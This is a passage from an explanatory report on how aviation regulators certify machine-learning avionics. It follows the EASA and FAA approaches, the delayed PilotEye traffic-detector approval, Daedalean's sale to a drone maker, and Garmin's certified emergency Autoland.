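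Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. However, it does not bring unsupervised camera landings closer to approval, because NPA 2025-07 covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people.

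### The FAA's approach and the industry standard

The FAA has taken a less formal route. Its 2024 roadmap does not forecast when any kind of AI will enter service, whereas EASA's includes a timeline that reaches fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The principles the FAA (2024) listed in a briefing on the roadmap include using existing regulations as far as possible and proceeding in small steps. An expert interviewed in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says the agency wants to learn from concrete projects instead of regulating every possibility in advance.

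A general framework takes years to write, but later applicants then know what to prepare. Case-by-case approval lets a first product go ahead without waiting for a framework, but its developer has to help invent the method, and the next applicant may not see the details of that method. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), a conference paper that compares the two regulators, describes their policies as complementary but different. It recommends harmonising them or, where that is not possible, finding ways for them to coexist. A company that sells on both continents might otherwise have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

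A shared industry standard could reduce this problem. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, merged their committees on AI in aviation in 2019. The joint committee had more than 500 members by 2021, when it published a review of the conflicts between machine learning and existing standards. It expected to publish a standard for the development process by the end of 2022.

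The committee missed that date. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes. The research for that report ended in September 2024, so these were apparently still lacking almost two years after the committee's target.

### PilotEye's long application

When the second joint project ended in May 2021, the partners announced that they had investigated every step of the W-shaped process, "opening the door" to certifying the first AI applications that assist people (AVweb, *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, 2021). PilotEye, the traffic detector for light aircraft, became the practical test of certification. Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, with EASA validating the application at the same time.

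According to Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, in April 2022 the FAA produced an issue paper for the project and EASA produced a certification review item. Regulators use these documents to settle how a novel feature in a single project can meet existing requirements, so the application did not depend on general rules for AI. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had tested the new concepts in practice before this project, and that the two agencies were following each other's progress to stay aligned.

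Avidyne and Daedalean are seeking approval of PilotEye at design assurance level C. Level C is enough on most light aircraft for the Hazardous failures that Cima and colleagues identified, but an airliner would need level B. Approval of PilotEye would therefore not automatically lead to approval on larger aircraft. Daedalean says level A would involve the same implementation steps, with more verification.

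The expected approval date has moved several times. Daedalean's roadmap gave 2023 for both PilotEye and its landing display. Warwick later reported, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, that the company expected approval of PilotEye by the end of 2024 or early 2025. At the Paris Air Show in June 2025, Gouverneur told Scerri (2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*) that he was aiming for the end of that year.

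Regulators review aircraft software in four audits, which broadly cover the plans, the development, the verification and the final evidence. In October 2025, AOPA reported that PilotEye had passed the first two and that the third had begun that summer. The regulators had therefore accepted the plans and the development work, but were still reviewing the test evidence nearly four years after the application.

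PilotEye still appears to have no certificate. In September, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) listed it among the AI products that companies are bringing to light aircraft, and neither Avidyne nor Daedalean's new owner seems to have announced an approval. They would have little reason not to announce the first approval of this kind.

No rival seems to be ahead of it either. AOPA reported in October 2025 that regulators had not certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Merlin, an American company developing autonomous flight systems, received a certificate in New Zealand in August 2026. The certificate lets the company approve designs internally, according to AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026), but does not certify its autonomous system.

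### A new owner with military plans

Destinus, the Dutch drone developer, announced on 5 January 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean. Destinus (2026) said that Daedalean would continue its work for civil aviation, including pilot assistance. But Destinus's founder, Mikhail Kokorich, said in ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) that the purchase would speed up autonomous systems for interceptors, cruise missiles and drones. Aerospace Testing International reported that Gouverneur, who had led Daedalean during the audits, moved to a post overseeing Destinus's military programmes.

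The sale does not end PilotEye's application, because Avidyne is the applicant, but Avidyne needs Daedalean's engineers to answer the auditors' questions about the network. Military work could help by paying for development and providing more flight data. Gouverneur had already called uncrewed and military aircraft "excellent proving grounds" for the company's civil products. But military work could also draw engineers away from a slow approval in a small market, and Gouverneur's own move suggests this risk is real.

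### A certified automatic landing without a camera

PilotEye can only put a symbol on a screen. While it was awaiting certification, regulators approved equipment with much more authority over the aircraft. In September 2026, AirPro News' *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO* (2026) reported that both agencies had certified Garmin's emergency landing system on another aircraft, a single-engine turboprop. If the pilot is incapacitated, the system chooses an airport, flies there and lands by itself.

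The difference is the kind of evidence each system needs. Garmin's Autoland uses satellite navigation and stored data on runways, terrain and obstacles, so it does not need a camera to find the runway. Engineers have decades of experience with errors in satellite positions, and aviation receivers can warn when a position is no longer reliable enough. The software that uses those positions can be developed under DO-178C. An emergency system also has an easier safety target, since the alternative is probably a crash.

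Daedalean had planned to enter the same market. Its roadmap set a 2024 date for a level B emergency landing system that would use its cameras to control the aircraft. Garmin's approval shows that regulators can accept a landing without a pilot, so automation itself was not the obstacle to that plan. But the comparison is not entirely fair to Daedalean, because Garmin is an established avionics manufacturer and Daedalean was seeking its first approval.

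Cameras could also help when jamming interrupts satellite guidance, and they could detect hazards that a satellite position does not reveal, such as a vehicle on the runway or a glider without a transponder. Garmin's certificate therefore cannot replace evidence about learned vision.

### Should advisory equipment pass sooner?

Developers argue that a system like PilotEye is a sensible first step because it cannot move the controls and the pilot is supposed to keep looking outside. In their 2021 project, the FAA and Daedalean likewise treated landing guidance for light aircraft as a low-risk first use of AI. One aim was to inform requirements for "non-required safety enhancing equipment", the FAA's term for optional equipment that improves safety. Delaying these systems also carries a risk, since a pilot without a detector may miss a glider that the detector would have found.

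Another expert interviewed by Autonomy Global goes further and sees no need to "reinvent assurance". This expert thinks engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional code. EASA is somewhat open to a lighter approach for low-risk uses. Its proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation" with AI in such areas, Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

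The FAA holds that AI must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. EASA is willing to adjust the amount of evidence it requires to the risk, but it will not let a new technology lower the level of safety. It also points out that people may trust AI too much, which weakens the claim that advisory equipment is low-risk.

Judging a function by its behaviour also requires a large sample. Showing by testing alone that a detector meets the Hazardous target for a light single-engine aircraft would take 300,000 hours without a failure. The evidence about data and training that developers find burdensome substitutes for those flight hours.

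A limited approval might be a reasonable compromise. A thousand aircraft each flying 300 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in one year, far more than any test campaign. But those hours would be useful as evidence only if someone could find the failures. Nobody would learn of a missed glider unless the system saved its video and somebody reviewed it, so early approval would be easier to defend if it came with such recording. Gouverneur said in 2025 that Daedalean was not yet using data collected by customers.

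It is also unclear how much of PilotEye's delay is due to the regulators. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean had developed a method with both agencies and had their guidance. If so, a lack of rules does not explain the delay since then. Producing the evidence may have taken longer than the company expected, or the auditors may have found problems in it.
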